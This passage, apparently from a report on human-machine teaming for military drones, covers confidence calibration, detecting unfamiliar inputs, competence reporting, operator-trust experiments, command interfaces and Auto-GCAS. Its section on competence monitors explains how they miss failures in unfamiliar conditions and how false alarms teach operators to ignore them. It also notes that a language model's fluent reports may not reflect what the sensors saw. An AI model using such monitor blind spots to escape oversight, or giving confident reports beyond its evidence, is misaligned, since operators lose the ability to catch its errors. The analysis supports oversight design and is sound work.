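| Confidence | Detections | Correct | Accuracy | Gap, in points | Contribution to ECE |
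|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 13 | 65% | 5 | 1.0 |
| 80% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 10 | 3.0 |
| 95% | 50 | 45 | 90% | 5 | 2.5 |
| All | 100 | 79 | 79% | | 6.5 |

The ECE is 6.5 percentage points. If Simpson's figures are averages over the whole test, the Air Force program's ECE was at least 65 points, the difference between 90 and 25.

A low ECE can hide serious miscalibration in particular conditions. Of the 30 detections at 80 per cent, 20 might have been made in clear air, with 17 correct, and 10 in haze, with only 4 correct. The table would look the same, but an operator working in haze would see "80 per cent" beside detections that were right 40 per cent of the time.

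A low expected calibration error (ECE) does not make a machine useful either. If the Air Force program, which was right about 25 per cent of the time, had reported 25 per cent confidence in every answer, its ECE would have been about zero, but the operator still could not have told which answers to accept.

Engineers can often lower the ECE by dividing every score by a constant before converting it to a confidence. They choose the constant that works best on a spare set of pictures, so it corrects the model only for conditions like those in the set. With a constant of 2, the drainage pipe's score would drop from 7 to 3.5, but the classifier would still be 97 per cent confident that the pipe was a missile.

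### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A separate program can check whether an input resembles the training data before anyone relies on the answer:

1. Engineers record the features of the training pictures.
2. The program measures how far each new picture lies from them.
3. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the program warns the operator or withholds the label.

If nearly all the training objects had ratios between 1 and 9, a detector would flag the pipe, whose ratio is 12. Photographs are harder to compare. Moving a camera slightly changes almost every pixel without changing the scene, so engineers usually compare the features the network has extracted rather than the pixels. But a network extracts features that were useful in training. If it never had to distinguish an overhead view from an oblique one, its features may be similar for both, and the detector will miss the change.

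Unfamiliar inputs are not always difficult, so a detector that flags every new shape of patrol area, for example, will raise some false alarms.

### Estimating uncertainty

A machine can be uncertain because the evidence is poor or because its training did not prepare it for the case. Engineers can often distinguish these causes by training several networks on the same pictures from different random starting points and comparing their answers.

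| Object | Confidence in "missile" from each network | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Blurred lorry | 55%, 54%, 56%, 55%, 55% | 55% |
| Drainage pipe | 98%, 90%, 55%, 20%, 12% | 55% |

A display that showed only the average would not distinguish between the two objects. The networks all rate the blurred picture as ambiguous, so a sharper one should help. Their outputs for the pipe differ because their training did not determine how to classify it, and a sharper picture may not reduce the disagreement. The operator would do better to look at the pipe personally or use another kind of sensor.

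Agreement between the networks is weaker evidence than it seems, because they are all trained on the same pictures. For example, all five could learn the same false link between trees and launchers.

### Reporting competence

An operator cannot tell from a drone's confidence in one label whether it can complete its mission. In January 2019, DARPA launched the Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML) programme to build systems that continuously assess their own performance and report it to their human partners. DARPA observed that autonomous systems at the time could not provide real-time feedback when weather or lighting changed their competence. According to DARPA's *CAML*, they also could not report how complete their training was for a given task, which factors might influence their actions or how likely they were to succeed.

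The agency planned three years of research and a year of demonstrations, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Four U.S. technology companies take on self-aware artificial intelligence*. The work had four parts:

- A system would identify the conditions it had met during learning.
- It would analyse its own behaviour, summarise it as general patterns and identify what controlled it.
- It would combine this knowledge into statements that people could understand.
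- Developers would demonstrate the result on military platforms.

The first two parts might have revealed the rule that failed the patrol agent in an L-shaped area, and the lack of variety in the agent's training, in time to warn the operator.

BAE Systems developed the MindfuL software with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for a DARPA machine-learning programme. According to Shephard Media's *DARPA machine-learning programme includes audit software*, the company said the first release could detect when a system entered an environment it had not been trained for. This is a developer's claim about a baseline capability. A useful competence report would also need to include whether the system can cope with the new environment.

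Other researchers have proposed that a machine report its "self-confidence", an estimate of its ability to do an assigned task. Hutchins and colleagues suggested in 2015 that unmanned vehicles could do this by indicating the limits of their competence. In a 2019 survey, Israelsen and Ahmed treated such reports as one kind of "algorithmic assurance", their term for any property or behaviour of a machine that raises or lowers a user's trust.

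A drone could estimate its self-confidence by simulating its mission many times with different winds, sensor faults and enemy positions. If it photographed the bridge by the deadline in 820 of 1,000 simulations, it would report 82 per cent. This figure covers the whole task, unlike the confidence in a label, but its accuracy depends on the simulator. If every simulation assumed that enemy radars stay where they are, the drone would report 82 per cent even against an opponent who moved them every night.

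### Handing control back

A system can refer a decision to a person when its confidence is low. Suppose the system in the calibration table acts alone only on the 50 detections in which it has 95 per cent confidence, and refers the rest to an operator who is right 80 per cent of the time. The machine gets 45 right and the operator 40, so together they get 85 of the 100 detections right, compared with 79 for the machine alone and 80 for the operator alone. The machine's confidence is imperfect, but it is good enough to divide the work. A rule that let the Air Force's program act alone at 90 per cent confidence, however, could have let most of its mistakes through.

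Referring a problem to the operator also takes time. A drone flying at 250 metres a second covers 2 km while a pilot takes eight seconds to look at the display and understand the problem. If an opponent has jammed the link, the drone will get no answer. Designers therefore need a fallback that does not depend on the operator, such as holding fire or flying to a safe area. Neither suits every situation. A drone that holds fire while defending a crewed aircraft may leave that aircraft exposed.

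An opponent could also exploit the fallback, so a very cautious system may rarely make a mistake and still be easy to keep out of the fight. If strange paint on vehicles makes drones withdraw, for example, painting the vehicles is cheaper than shooting the drones down.

A commander can instead limit where people use the machine. Cropsey, who led the Air Force's battle-network programmes, preferred narrow uses where operators have a good intuition for what the results should look like, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*. Operators can then second-guess the machine even if it gives no warning. But the military often wants a machine for work that is too fast or complex for anyone's intuition.

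### Performance in recent systems

Breaking Defense (2025) reports that in a 2025 Air Force experiment on planning attacks, AI tools produced plans about 400 times faster than human staff, but some of the plans would not have worked. Major General Robert Claude, who described the results, said the errors were subtle. He said a plan might, for example, assign an infrared-guided weapon to a target without taking account of cloud (The War Zone, *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*).

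Claude expected later versions to make fewer such errors, but said that a person would have to check the plans for the foreseeable future. Checking could use up much of the time saved. If a tool writes ten plans in ten seconds and a planner needs five minutes to check each one, checking takes 50 minutes. If two of the plans were doubtful, a reliable warning about them would cut this to ten minutes. A warning that missed one of the two would be worse than no warning if the planner stopped checking the plans that weren't flagged.

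Performance also varies greatly with conditions. Maven, the US military's software for finding objects in imagery, identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, according to Pentagon data published by Bloomberg in 2024 and cited by Military Times. In adverse conditions such as bad weather, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent. An operator who knew only the overall figure would expect the software to be about twice as accurate in those conditions as it was. Newer versions may do better.

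### Whether disclosure improves operators' choices

Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) studied an aid for telling friend from foe. A device on a soldier's rifle sends a laser signal, and a device on a friendly soldier's helmet replies. No reply may mean an enemy, a civilian or a friend with a broken device. In *Combat Identification (15au)*, a summary of the Canadian research project, Bryant (2009) reports that participants in a simulation had difficulty estimating the aid's reliability. They trusted it according to how reliable they believed it was, so a wrong belief could lead them to rely on it too much or too little. When the researchers told them the true reliability, their trust and reliance became appropriate.

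The researchers calculated how willing to shoot an ideal participant would be, given the aid's reliability and the consequences of each error, and compared each person with that standard. This let them distinguish people who relied on the aid better from those who just relied on it more, which they could not have done by counting agreement with the aid alone.

However, an accurate reliability figure can become outdated even if the device does not change. Suppose one friendly device in five fails to reply, enemies never reply and there are no civilians.

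| Mix of 100 contacts | No reply from enemies | No reply from friends | Chance that a silent contact is an enemy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 enemies, 50 friends | 50 | 10 | 83% |
| 10 enemies, 90 friends | 10 | 18 | 36% |

A soldier who learned the first figure in training and then patrolled among mostly friendly troops would badly overestimate the danger from a silent contact.

How a display presents an aid's reliability also affects how well people use the aid. In a later experiment in the Canadian project, participants distinguished friends from enemies better when a symbol faded as reliability fell. They also relied on the aid more appropriately when the display combined the aid's answer and reliability instead of showing them separately.

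*Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) tested whether continually updating an aid's confidence figure works better than giving a fixed reliability figure. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator with a neural-network aid that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the others also saw its current confidence. Those who saw the updated figure had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work, which is useful when the aid's advice may be wrong.

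Another icing experiment, by Sarter and others, shows why that habit matters. Pilots did better with accurate advice than with no aid, but worse when the advice was inaccurate. The harm was greatest when the icing was unfamiliar and when the display gave instructions instead of describing the problem. A machine's confidence is also most likely to be wrong in unfamiliar conditions.

A third experiment, reported in Spain and Bliss's *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, seems to suggest that showing a machine's confidence does harm. In it, 41 students looked for a military target in simulated radar images, each visible for one second. A coloured bar then showed an automated aid's confidence that a target was present. As the aid's confidence rose, students more often reported a target in images that had none. Spain and Bliss compare this to automation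 bias, the habit of using a machine's cue in place of one's own judgement.

The aid's confidence was accurate. Targets were present in 75 per cent of the images for which it gave 75 per cent confidence, and its other confidence levels matched in the same way. The averages for clear images, calculated from the 24 images at each level, give a different impression.

| Aid's confidence | Images without a target | Share of these in which students reported one | Number of false reports | Correct answers out of 24 |
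|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 18 | 26% | 4.7 | 16.8 |
| 50% | 12 | 40% | 4.8 | 14.9 |
| 75% | 6 | 63% | 3.8 | 16.8 |

The share of false reports rose, but their number was lowest at 75 per cent because few of those images lacked a target. Someone who answered "target" at 75 per cent confidence and "no target" at 25 per cent would have got 18 right each time, slightly more than the students did. The students were therefore mostly sensible to follow the bar, and might have done better by following it more. It would have been disastrous to follow the 2021 Air Force program as willingly.

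Spain and Bliss provide a better case for automation bias. They told some students that an aid was an advanced system and others that it was obsolete, although it performed identically for both groups. When images were poor and the aid's confidence was 50 per cent, students with the "advanced" aid reported a target in 68 per cent of the images that contained none, compared with 58 per cent for students with the "obsolete" one. Marketing could have a similar effect on a military operator who cannot see the evidence clearly.

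Motherboard describes later Canadian work on an aid that automatically marks possible targets. Hollands said that participants who knew which way the aid was biased followed that bias more closely, and that they detected targets much better with the aid than without it, whatever its bias. The better detection is encouraging, but knowing about a bias should help people correct for it, and it is not obvious that following the bias more closely does so.

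Recent research pays more attention to how reliability changes during use. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) argues that people need to recalibrate their reliance when a system's performance fluctuates or conflicts with other information. *Calibrating Trust in Autonomous Systems in a Dynamic Environment* (Okamura and Yamada) proposes detecting poorly calibrated trust from the operator's behaviour. A system might, for example, warn only an operator who keeps accepting its answers after its reliability has dropped. This would spare a busy pilot constant updates, but the system would still need a sound estimate of its own reliability to time the warning correctly.

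### Missed failures and false alarms

A monitor that checks a machine's competence will also make mistakes. The most dangerous mistakes are missed failures, because operators may take the lack of a warning as reassurance. Suppose a machine makes 100 errors over many missions, and an operator who checks every answer catches 50 of them. With a monitor, the operator checks only the flagged answers and corrects those that are wrong.

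| Conditions | Errors the monitor flags | Errors that get through | Errors that get through without a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 70 | 30 | 50 |
| Unfamiliar | 20 | 80 | 50 |

The monitor helps as long as it catches more errors than the operator would have caught alone. In unfamiliar conditions, it lets through 30 more errors than an attentive operator would. The operator would have stopped checking because the monitor had worked well in familiar conditions.

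False alarms cause a different problem. If a monitor checks a drone's competence once a second, it makes 14,400 checks on a four-hour flight. Even a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000 produces about 14 false alarms per flight. If the drone exceeds its competence only once in ten flights, the pilot gets about 144 false alarms for each real alarm and will soon learn to ignore the alarms.

Designers could require three bad checks in a row before sounding an alarm. This would nearly eliminate false alarms if each were independent of the last, but whatever confuses the monitor, such as a patch of cloud, usually stays in view for several seconds, so many would remain. The rule would also delay every real warning by two seconds.

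Raising the alarm threshold reduces false alarms but makes the monitor miss more failures. The right setting depends on what the operator can do about an alarm. A false alarm on the way to a target may just make a pilot glance at the display, but during an attack it could distract the pilot from a real missile.

A monitor can avoid some of this trade-off by using different information from the machine it checks. The Defense Science Board allowed for other machines, as well as people, to determine whether a system is working within its competence. For the attack plans, a simple program could compare each weapon's guidance with the weather forecast and reject an infrared weapon where thick cloud was expected, regardless of the planning software's confidence. Gaps in the planner's training data would not affect this check. But it would cover only the faults its programmers thought of, so testers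 would also have to run the whole system in conditions that neither the planner's developers nor the monitor's had prepared for, and count the failures that produced no warning.

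## How operators and machines communicate

A machine's warning is useful only if the operator understands it in time, and the operator also has to tell the machine what to do. Many designers want to make this exchange more like a conversation between people. That could save operators a lot of effort, but it could also lead them to think a machine understands more than it does.

### What people convey without a menu

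People talking to each other can notice and correct a misunderstanding in seconds. Suppose a sergeant tells a soldier to check the grey building, but there are two. The soldier looks at the nearer one and asks, a little slowly, "The grey one?" The sergeant hears the doubt and says, "The one with the tower." The soldier repeats "Tower" to confirm and sets off. A menu would have accepted a click on the wrong building, and a joystick gives the machine no way to ask which building the operator meant.

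Hendrickson (2019), in *Overcoming the Barriers to Human-Machine Teams*, describes a 2016 study in which Gervits and colleagues examined how teams make such repairs. Teams that made more repairs may have needed less effort overall, because members adjusted their words to their partner's point of view. The researchers concluded that collaboration depended most on the ability to establish common ground efficiently and maintain it.

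A speaker's tone also conveys how certain they are. If a wingman hesitates before saying "It's clear," the pilot knows to look again. A synthetic voice may sound exactly the same whether its report is a guess or a certainty. Designers can add a confidence figure, but it replaces the hesitation only if it is accurate.

### Common ground

Common ground is the knowledge that two parties share and know they share. Knowing what is shared matters because people leave out whatever they think the other party already knows. If a pilot wrongly believes that a drone's map marks a friendly village, the pilot will not mention the village. If the map does mark it but the pilot does not know this, the pilot will waste time describing where it is.

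Goals are part of common ground. The Defense Science Board gives an example from airliner accidents of the 1990s, in which the crew was still trying to land while the flight computer was executing a go-around, abandoning the landing and climbing. In such a conflict, each side's response makes sense given its goal, and more effort from either side makes the conflict worse.

The crew needed to know one fact, that the computer had started a go-around, so that they could cancel it or go along with it. A friendlier voice would not have solved this problem. The Patriot director who ordered launchers to ready in 2003 similarly did not know, or had forgotten, one fact about the system's mode.

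The board thought that better training could help with such conflicts, but that future autonomous systems might also need to be more aware of the operator's goals. It noted that people and machines may express the same goal in different terms. A pilot may want to "protect the convoy" while the drone's software minimises the time that enemy aircraft spend within 20 km of it. The two goals match until the convoy splits in half. A machine may infer the operator's goal incorrectly, so it should show the operator its inference before acting on it.

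### One order through four interfaces

The order "Search the valley and avoid the village" does not specify where the valley ends or what the drone should look for, even though it sounds clear. "Avoid" could mean not flying over the village, staying out of earshot or not filming it. The order also does not cover what the drone should do if a suspicious lorry drives into the village.

With a point-and-click interface, the operator marks a dozen points along a route, sets the altitude and camera, and draws a boundary around the village. The map shows where the drone will go, so the order is easy to check. But the order does not include its purpose, so if cloud blocks the route, the software has no basis for deciding whether to search lower down or turn back.

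A play is a pre-agreed package of actions, like a move that a sports team has practised. For example, an operator calls "search area" and selects a valley, and the software proposes a drone and a route. The operator sees that the route crosses a village and adds a 2 km exclusion zone. Zacharias and colleagues describe a "playbook" system in which an operator can specify only the type of play and its location, fill in every detail, or control a vehicle manually. But a play offers only the options its designers foresaw, so it may have no setting for "follow the lorry, but stop at the village".

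Restricted speech uses a small vocabulary in a fixed order, as military radio does. The operator might say "Search area Bravo. Exclude zone Delta. Report vehicles", and the machine would read the order back. This leaves the operator's hands free, but somebody has to name the areas beforehand, and the operator has to remember the permitted words under stress.

A language model lets the operator say "Look up the valley for lorries, but keep well away from the village." The operator needs no special vocabulary and can add a reason, such as not wanting to frighten the villagers. The model then has to turn "well away" into a distance. If it replies only that it will keep well away from the village, the operator still doesn't know the distance. It would be better to reply that the drone will stay 2 km from the nearest house and draw that line on the map.

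The times in this comparison are invented.

| Interface | Time to give and check the order | Likeliest misunderstanding | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point-and-click | 90 seconds | The machine does not know the purpose | Look at the route on the map |
| Play | 15 seconds | The play lacks an option the operator needs | Look at the proposed route and settings |
| Restricted speech | 12 seconds | The machine mishears a word, or the operator forgets one | Listen to the read-back |
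| Free conversation | 10 seconds | An ordinary word has several meanings | Compare the machine's detailed plan with the order |

Conversation is fastest here, but repairing misunderstandings can cancel its advantage. If each repair takes 40 seconds and 5 per cent of plays need one, a play takes 17 seconds on average. If 20 per cent of conversations need one, a conversation takes 18 seconds on average. Conversation is faster than a play only if fewer than 17.5 per cent of conversations need repair. These figures count only the misunderstandings that the operator notices, and the drone will act on the others.

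Operators can also combine methods. Zacharias and colleagues suggest more research on letting people sketch on a map as they speak. An operator could circle the village and say "Stay out of here".

### The IMPACT trials

The Air Force Research Laboratory built a prototype control station called IMPACT that lets one person direct air, ground and sea vehicles defending a simulated base. When the operator calls a play to watch a building, one program recommends a vehicle based on travel time and fuel. Another plans a route around no-fly zones, and a third warns the operator if the vehicle will be late. Draper, Calhoun and colleagues (2017), in *Intelligent Multi-Unmanned Vehicle Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies (Impact)*, reported that the approach helped operators effectively manage a dozen simulated vehicles.

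Two of the laboratory's experiments let operators call plays by mouse, touchscreen or voice. In one, six people with military experience completed a 20-minute mission. The speech system got about 22 per cent of words wrong, and only two people used it. Nobody completed a play correctly by touch.

The researchers then made the touch targets slightly larger and expanded the speech system's vocabulary from 84 words to 322. Eight operators tried the new version in hour-long missions and called 388 plays, almost all with a mouse, only three by voice and none by touch. They still performed better on several measures with IMPACT than with a comparison system that had no plays.

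The error rate helps to explain why. If a system mishears 22 per cent of words and the errors are independent, it will get a five-word order entirely right only 29 per cent of the time. Yet operators mostly chose speech when asking the software a question, such as which vehicle could reach a place soonest. A misheard question usually wastes only a few seconds, but a misheard order may send a vehicle to the wrong place.

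Zacharias and colleagues cite these trials as evidence that a mouse and keyboard are more efficient for a seated person who makes frequent inputs. They recommend finding the best method for each task instead of offering every method for every task. Speech is most useful when a person's hands or eyes are busy, as a pilot's often are. Speech recognition has improved greatly since 2017, so the trials are weak evidence against voice control today.

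Operators also need to see what happens after they give an order. *Lessons Learned and Future Direction of a Teaming Interface* (Frost, Ruff and Behymer, 2022) describes a study in which 24 people used IMPACT's task list, half with a human teammate and half with an autonomous one. Participants rated the list highly but wanted to see each task's progress at a glance instead of opening a separate window. The designers added a bar under each task that fills in as its parts are completed, but had not yet tested it.

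Other studies disagree on how many vehicles one person can manage. McGuire and Monarrez (2021), in *Effectiveness of Human-Autonomy Teams in UAV Operations*, report that five of six operators violated airspace restrictions when managing more than one ScanEagle, a small surveillance drone. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (2023) draws a more optimistic conclusion from a field exercise at Fort Campbell in November 2021. But the study measured only two trained commanders, both from the team that ran the swarm, so ordinary operators might do less well.

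### Plain-language orders for drone fleets

In January 2026, the Pentagon announced a prize challenge worth up to $100 million for an "Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator", software that turns voice, text or touch commands into actions by a mixed fleet. The Defense Innovation Unit's announcement, *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026), quotes Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who then led the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. He wanted people to command through plain language that expresses "desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities" instead of clicking through menus, and to understand at all times what the system was doing and why. According to Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’*, the Pentagon hopes any service member will be able to give such orders without special training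 as a remote pilot.

In November, the department said the programme had advanced. ExecutiveGov's *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* reports that evaluators had tested entries live and considered whether they reduced operators' workload, but that the department will publish the results only when the competition ends. In Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026), an official involved in the effort says the department and industry are building capabilities that "cut operator workload", but this remains a sponsor's claim until the results are published.

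Companies make similar claims. According to NextGen Defense, Scout AI's Fury Orchestrator interprets spoken commands and verifies mission plans before assigning roles to vehicles. Such a check could be useful, but a feasible and safe plan can still differ from what the operator meant, for example by sending a drone to search the wrong valley.

Donovan's four items also resemble the settings of a play. AI Spectrum India's *The US Defence announces 100m prize for AI orchastrator* describes the goal as translating a person's intent into valid, logged and auditable commands. A language model could do this by choosing a play and filling in its settings from what the operator says in their own words. The operator would check the settings on a map, and the drone would receive only a structured order.

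Maritime Magazines' *Team Players* imagines using natural-language technology to command armed undersea drones. The order in its scenario ends with the authorisation "RYAN ZERO-TWO-NINER", and the drone acknowledges the order before attacking. The exchange sounds much more like military radio than ordinary conversation. The authorisation code also provides a way to check that the speaker has the right to give the order, which fluent speech does not.

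### Directing drones from a cockpit

A fighter pilot has less time and space than an operator at a desk. In October 2025, an F-22 pilot used a tablet to control an MQ-20, a General Atomics drone that stands in for future combat aircraft. Lockheed Martin (2025), which led the demonstration, said the flight showed a pilot commanding drones through "simple and intuitive interfaces". But a General Atomics vice president has acknowledged that it is really hard to manage a tablet while flying a jet and operating its weapons, according to SlashGear's *Unmanned Fighter Plays Wingman For F-22 Raptor Pilots*.

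In a second test in February 2026, government autonomy software on the F-22 and a newer pilot interface replaced the tablet set-up. The pilot ordered the drone to fly to waypoints, patrol and engage simulated threats, according to Air Force Times' *F-22 Raptor, MQ-20 drone complete manned-unmanned flight exercise* (2026), which relied on a company release. These orders are similar to plays. SlashGear calls the new interface more seamless, but a successful demonstration does not show how much of the pilot's attention the interface took.

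Tests of CCAs have so far revealed little more. Collins Aerospace says its Sidekick software can adjust to a pilot's preferences, but in a four-hour test on a YFQ-42A, the person managing the aircraft was on the ground, according to Airforce Technology. When an F-22 pilot directed a YFQ-44A in October 2026, the Air Force did not disclose the specific manoeuvres or combat tasks, according to Airforce Technology's *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*. Outsiders therefore cannot judge how difficult the orders were to give or carry out. The published accounts of these flights do not mention pilots giving drones spoken orders, so they do not show how well voice control would work.

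In December 2026, Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior Air Force acquisition official, warned that "we risk drowning people in the data" once everything is connected. He said operators already face an overwhelming mental load. He wants the controls for Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) to be like a phone, which is very complex inside but simple to use. *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that the Air Force has not made clear how many drones each pilot will manage. Past proposals range from three to eight.

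The pilot's reading load could grow quickly as drones are added. If each drone sends a message every 20 seconds and the pilot needs three seconds to read it, seven drones would require 21 seconds of reading every 20 seconds.

| Drones | Messages per minute | Reading time per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 9 seconds |
| 3 | 9 | 27 seconds |
| 8 | 24 | 72 seconds |

With eight drones, the pilot could not keep up with the messages even by doing nothing else. If only one message in ten required a decision and the display hid the rest, the pilot would receive about 2.4 messages a minute, which would take 24 seconds at ten seconds each. That is manageable only if the software hides the right messages. A phone's designers can hide most of its workings because its owner seldom needs them, but a pilot deciding whether to fire may need a detail that the software classified as routine.

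Having the drones speak might not help. The pilot is already listening to radio calls and cockpit warnings, and Zacharias and colleagues note that audible alerts may be less useful where people talk a lot. A pilot can also skim a list of eight messages faster than eight voices can read them out.

### Whether natural communication makes a machine trustworthy

Hendrickson makes a strong case for using natural language, because soldiers in combat have no time to translate their orders into a machine's terms or interpret complicated outputs. Having the machine do the translating would remove this burden, but it would also hide the translation from the operator. An operator who tells the machine to "keep well away" from a village, rather than drawing a boundary around it, leaves the machine to decide where the boundary is, and may not realise it.

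Fluent language can also make people overestimate a machine, as it did with the ELIZA program in the 1960s. For this reason, Zacharias and colleagues warned against making systems appear too human. However, ELIZA's users were not supervising weapons, so their reaction does not show how strongly fluent language would affect trained operators.

Language models are far more capable than ELIZA, so an operator may be right to think that a model has understood an order. But the operator may also mistake the model's command of English for evidence that the drone can search a valley, when the model may be separate from the software that flies the drone. The model's reports may not reflect what the sensors detected, just as a written rationale may not reflect how a classifier chose its label. The model could report "The valley is clear" in perfect English when cloud had hidden half of it. A human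 observer who had seen only half the valley would probably sound less certain.

Zacharias and colleagues mention Toby Walsh's proposed "Turing Red Flag Law", which would require an autonomous system to identify itself as one at the start of any interaction. This would help people who might mistake a machine for a person. It would do little for a pilot who already knows that the wingman is a drone but may still misjudge what it understands.

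Military radio practice suggests that natural communication isn't always reliable. Soldiers speak the same language and train together, yet they restrict their speech on the radio because ordinary words can be dangerous. A soldier who misses a message asks the sender to "say again", because "repeat" tells artillery to fire the same mission again. An operator usually has less common ground with a machine than with another soldier, which is even more reason to restrict the wording of its orders.

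Restricted codes, however, work only for situations that somebody foresaw. An operator who sees children in a vehicle the drone is following may have no code word for this. A sensible compromise would let operators use ordinary speech for questions, explanations and surprises, but require a fixed form for any order that could cause serious harm.

A machine that uses language fluently can still misunderstand an order. The best safeguard is for it to read the order back before acting, in more specific terms than the operator used. A phrase such as "two kilometres from the nearest house" gives the operator something to correct. But read-back takes time, and a busy operator may start approving every plan out of habit. Read-back will work best if the machine repeats only the details it had to interpret, such as a distance the operator didn't specify.

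Operators may also forget to answer. In the later IMPACT experiment, two people who called plays by voice did not confirm them promptly, and completing those calls took about 14 minutes on average. Designers have to decide what a machine should do when it gets no reply. A drone could reasonably begin searching a valley while it waits, because the operator can still redirect it, but it should not fire a missile, because the missile may be impossible to recall.

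## Training and shared experience

More practice might have helped the operators who left the IMPACT software waiting for an answer form better habits. Practice can also teach operators when to trust a machine. In the earlier radar example, an operator who recognises familiar conditions 60 per cent of the time gets 79 per cent of answers right, compared with 80 per cent without the machine. If practice raises that rate to 90 per cent, the operator gets 83.5 per cent right with the same machine.

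The Defense Science Board proposed two ways to give operators this knowledge when machines learn and might therefore surprise their teammates. A human teammate could read a history of the machine's training or rehearse missions with it.

### A service record for a machine

The board compared the training history to a soldier's service history and rank, which tell colleagues roughly what to expect. It did not specify what the training history should contain. These invented entries show what might help the operator of a patrol drone.

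| Entry | Example | How an operator could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Software version | Version 4.2, installed on 3 June | Treat results from older versions with caution |
| Training conditions | Rectangular areas, daylight, no jamming | Watch closely at night or in an L-shaped area |
| Results by task | 300 patrols with no faults; 40 escorts with 6 faults | Expect more trouble on escorts |
| Recent experience | Two weeks of learning over desert | Check its habits before flying over hills |

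The comparison with rank is less helpful. An army promotes a sergeant partly because it expects the sergeant's competence to carry over to new duties, but a machine's competence may not carry over. The drone in the table would look like a veteran on patrol and a novice on escort, and a single rank would hide the difference.

Soldiers also have separate histories, whereas drones running the same software share its faults. If one drone turns the wrong way in an L-shaped area, that error should appear in the record of every drone with the same version. But if each drone keeps learning in service, their behaviour will diverge, and a pilot who borrows one from another squadron will need that drone's own history, which an agent manual describing the software in general would not contain.

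### Rehearsing together

Rehearsing together would let people and machines learn from experience what to expect of each other. The Defense Science Board also wanted them to develop tactics together, and wanted operators at all levels to use test and evaluation methods in routine training.

A squadron could do this easily by asking pilots to predict the drone's next action at set points in an exercise and recording how often they are right. If a pilot predicts 48 of 50 actions on patrol but only 30 of 50 on escort, the instructor knows that the pilot should practise escort next. A questionnaire about trust would not reveal this, because a pilot can feel confident about both tasks.

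Rehearsal lets operators see a system's behaviour first-hand, but only over a small number of missions. A crew might fly 20 practice missions with a drone, while the drone's training record could summarise thousands of simulated ones. The record is therefore a better guide to rare faults, though crews learn more from rehearsal about what an approaching fault looks like from the cockpit.

Trust also changes as people gain experience, so a single measurement may soon be out of date. Wang et al. (2025) reviewed more than 200 hours of test flights between 2021 and 2023 with an aircraft that can fly with or without a pilot. They argue that the usual models are too static, because trust varies with the factors behind it even during normal autonomous flight. Other researchers have tried to follow these changes during a mission by having operators update a simple trust score or by tracking where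 pilots look. Either method could show an instructor when trust changed, but the instructor would still have to compare those changes with the machine's performance.

### How Auto-GCAS takes control

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) is the best-documented case of pilots coming to trust an autonomous system in service. It prevents "controlled flight into terrain", in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. This can happen when pilots lose their sense of which way is up, fixate on a target or lose consciousness in a tight turn. Such crashes account for 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024).

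Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* describes how the system, which the company developed with the Air Force Research Laboratory and NASA, decides to act:

1. It uses precise navigation data to track the aircraft.
2. It combines this with a stored map of the terrain and data on how the aircraft performs, and predicts whether a collision is imminent.
3. If so, it waits until the last instant, then rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5g, or five times the force of gravity.

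It returns control once the danger has passed. Pilots can override it during a flight or switch it off.

Auto-GCAS has one purpose and one manoeuvre, so it is closer to automation than to autonomy as this report defines them, although Lockheed Martin calls it autonomous. Pilots still have to trust it a good deal, because it takes the controls without their approval.

Earlier systems only warned the pilot. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) explain in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* that these warnings were prone to false alarms and useless to an unconscious pilot. A conscious pilot could also misunderstand the warning or make the wrong escape manoeuvre.

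### The nuisance budget

The designers of Auto-GCAS ranked three principles. The system must first do no harm to the pilot or aircraft, then avoid impeding the mission, and then prevent collisions. Putting the system's purpose last makes sense because a pilot who finds the system annoying can turn it off. A system that could prevent 98 per cent of crashes would prevent only about 78 per cent if pilots switched it off for a fifth of their dangerous flying. A system that could prevent 90 per cent would save more lives if pilots always left it on.

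Engineers had pilots fly towards terrain in various conditions and pull up when they reached the limit of their comfort, to find out when an automatic recovery would be a nuisance. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they intended. Lyons and colleagues define the "nuisance budget" as the time between the moment when an automatic recovery stops being a nuisance to the pilot and the moment when the aircraft's hardest possible recovery would only just clear the ground. The system has to act within that time.

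Earlier designers had defined a nuisance by height above the ground. An aircraft 600 metres up has 12 seconds before impact if it is descending at 50 metres a second, but only three seconds at 200 metres a second. A system that always acted at 600 metres might interrupt the first pilot needlessly and act too late to save the second. Measuring the time left before impact avoids both problems.

The tests also showed that pilots wanted an aggressive recovery. A gentle one would have to begin earlier, when the pilot might still be planning to pull up.

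### From resistance to acceptance

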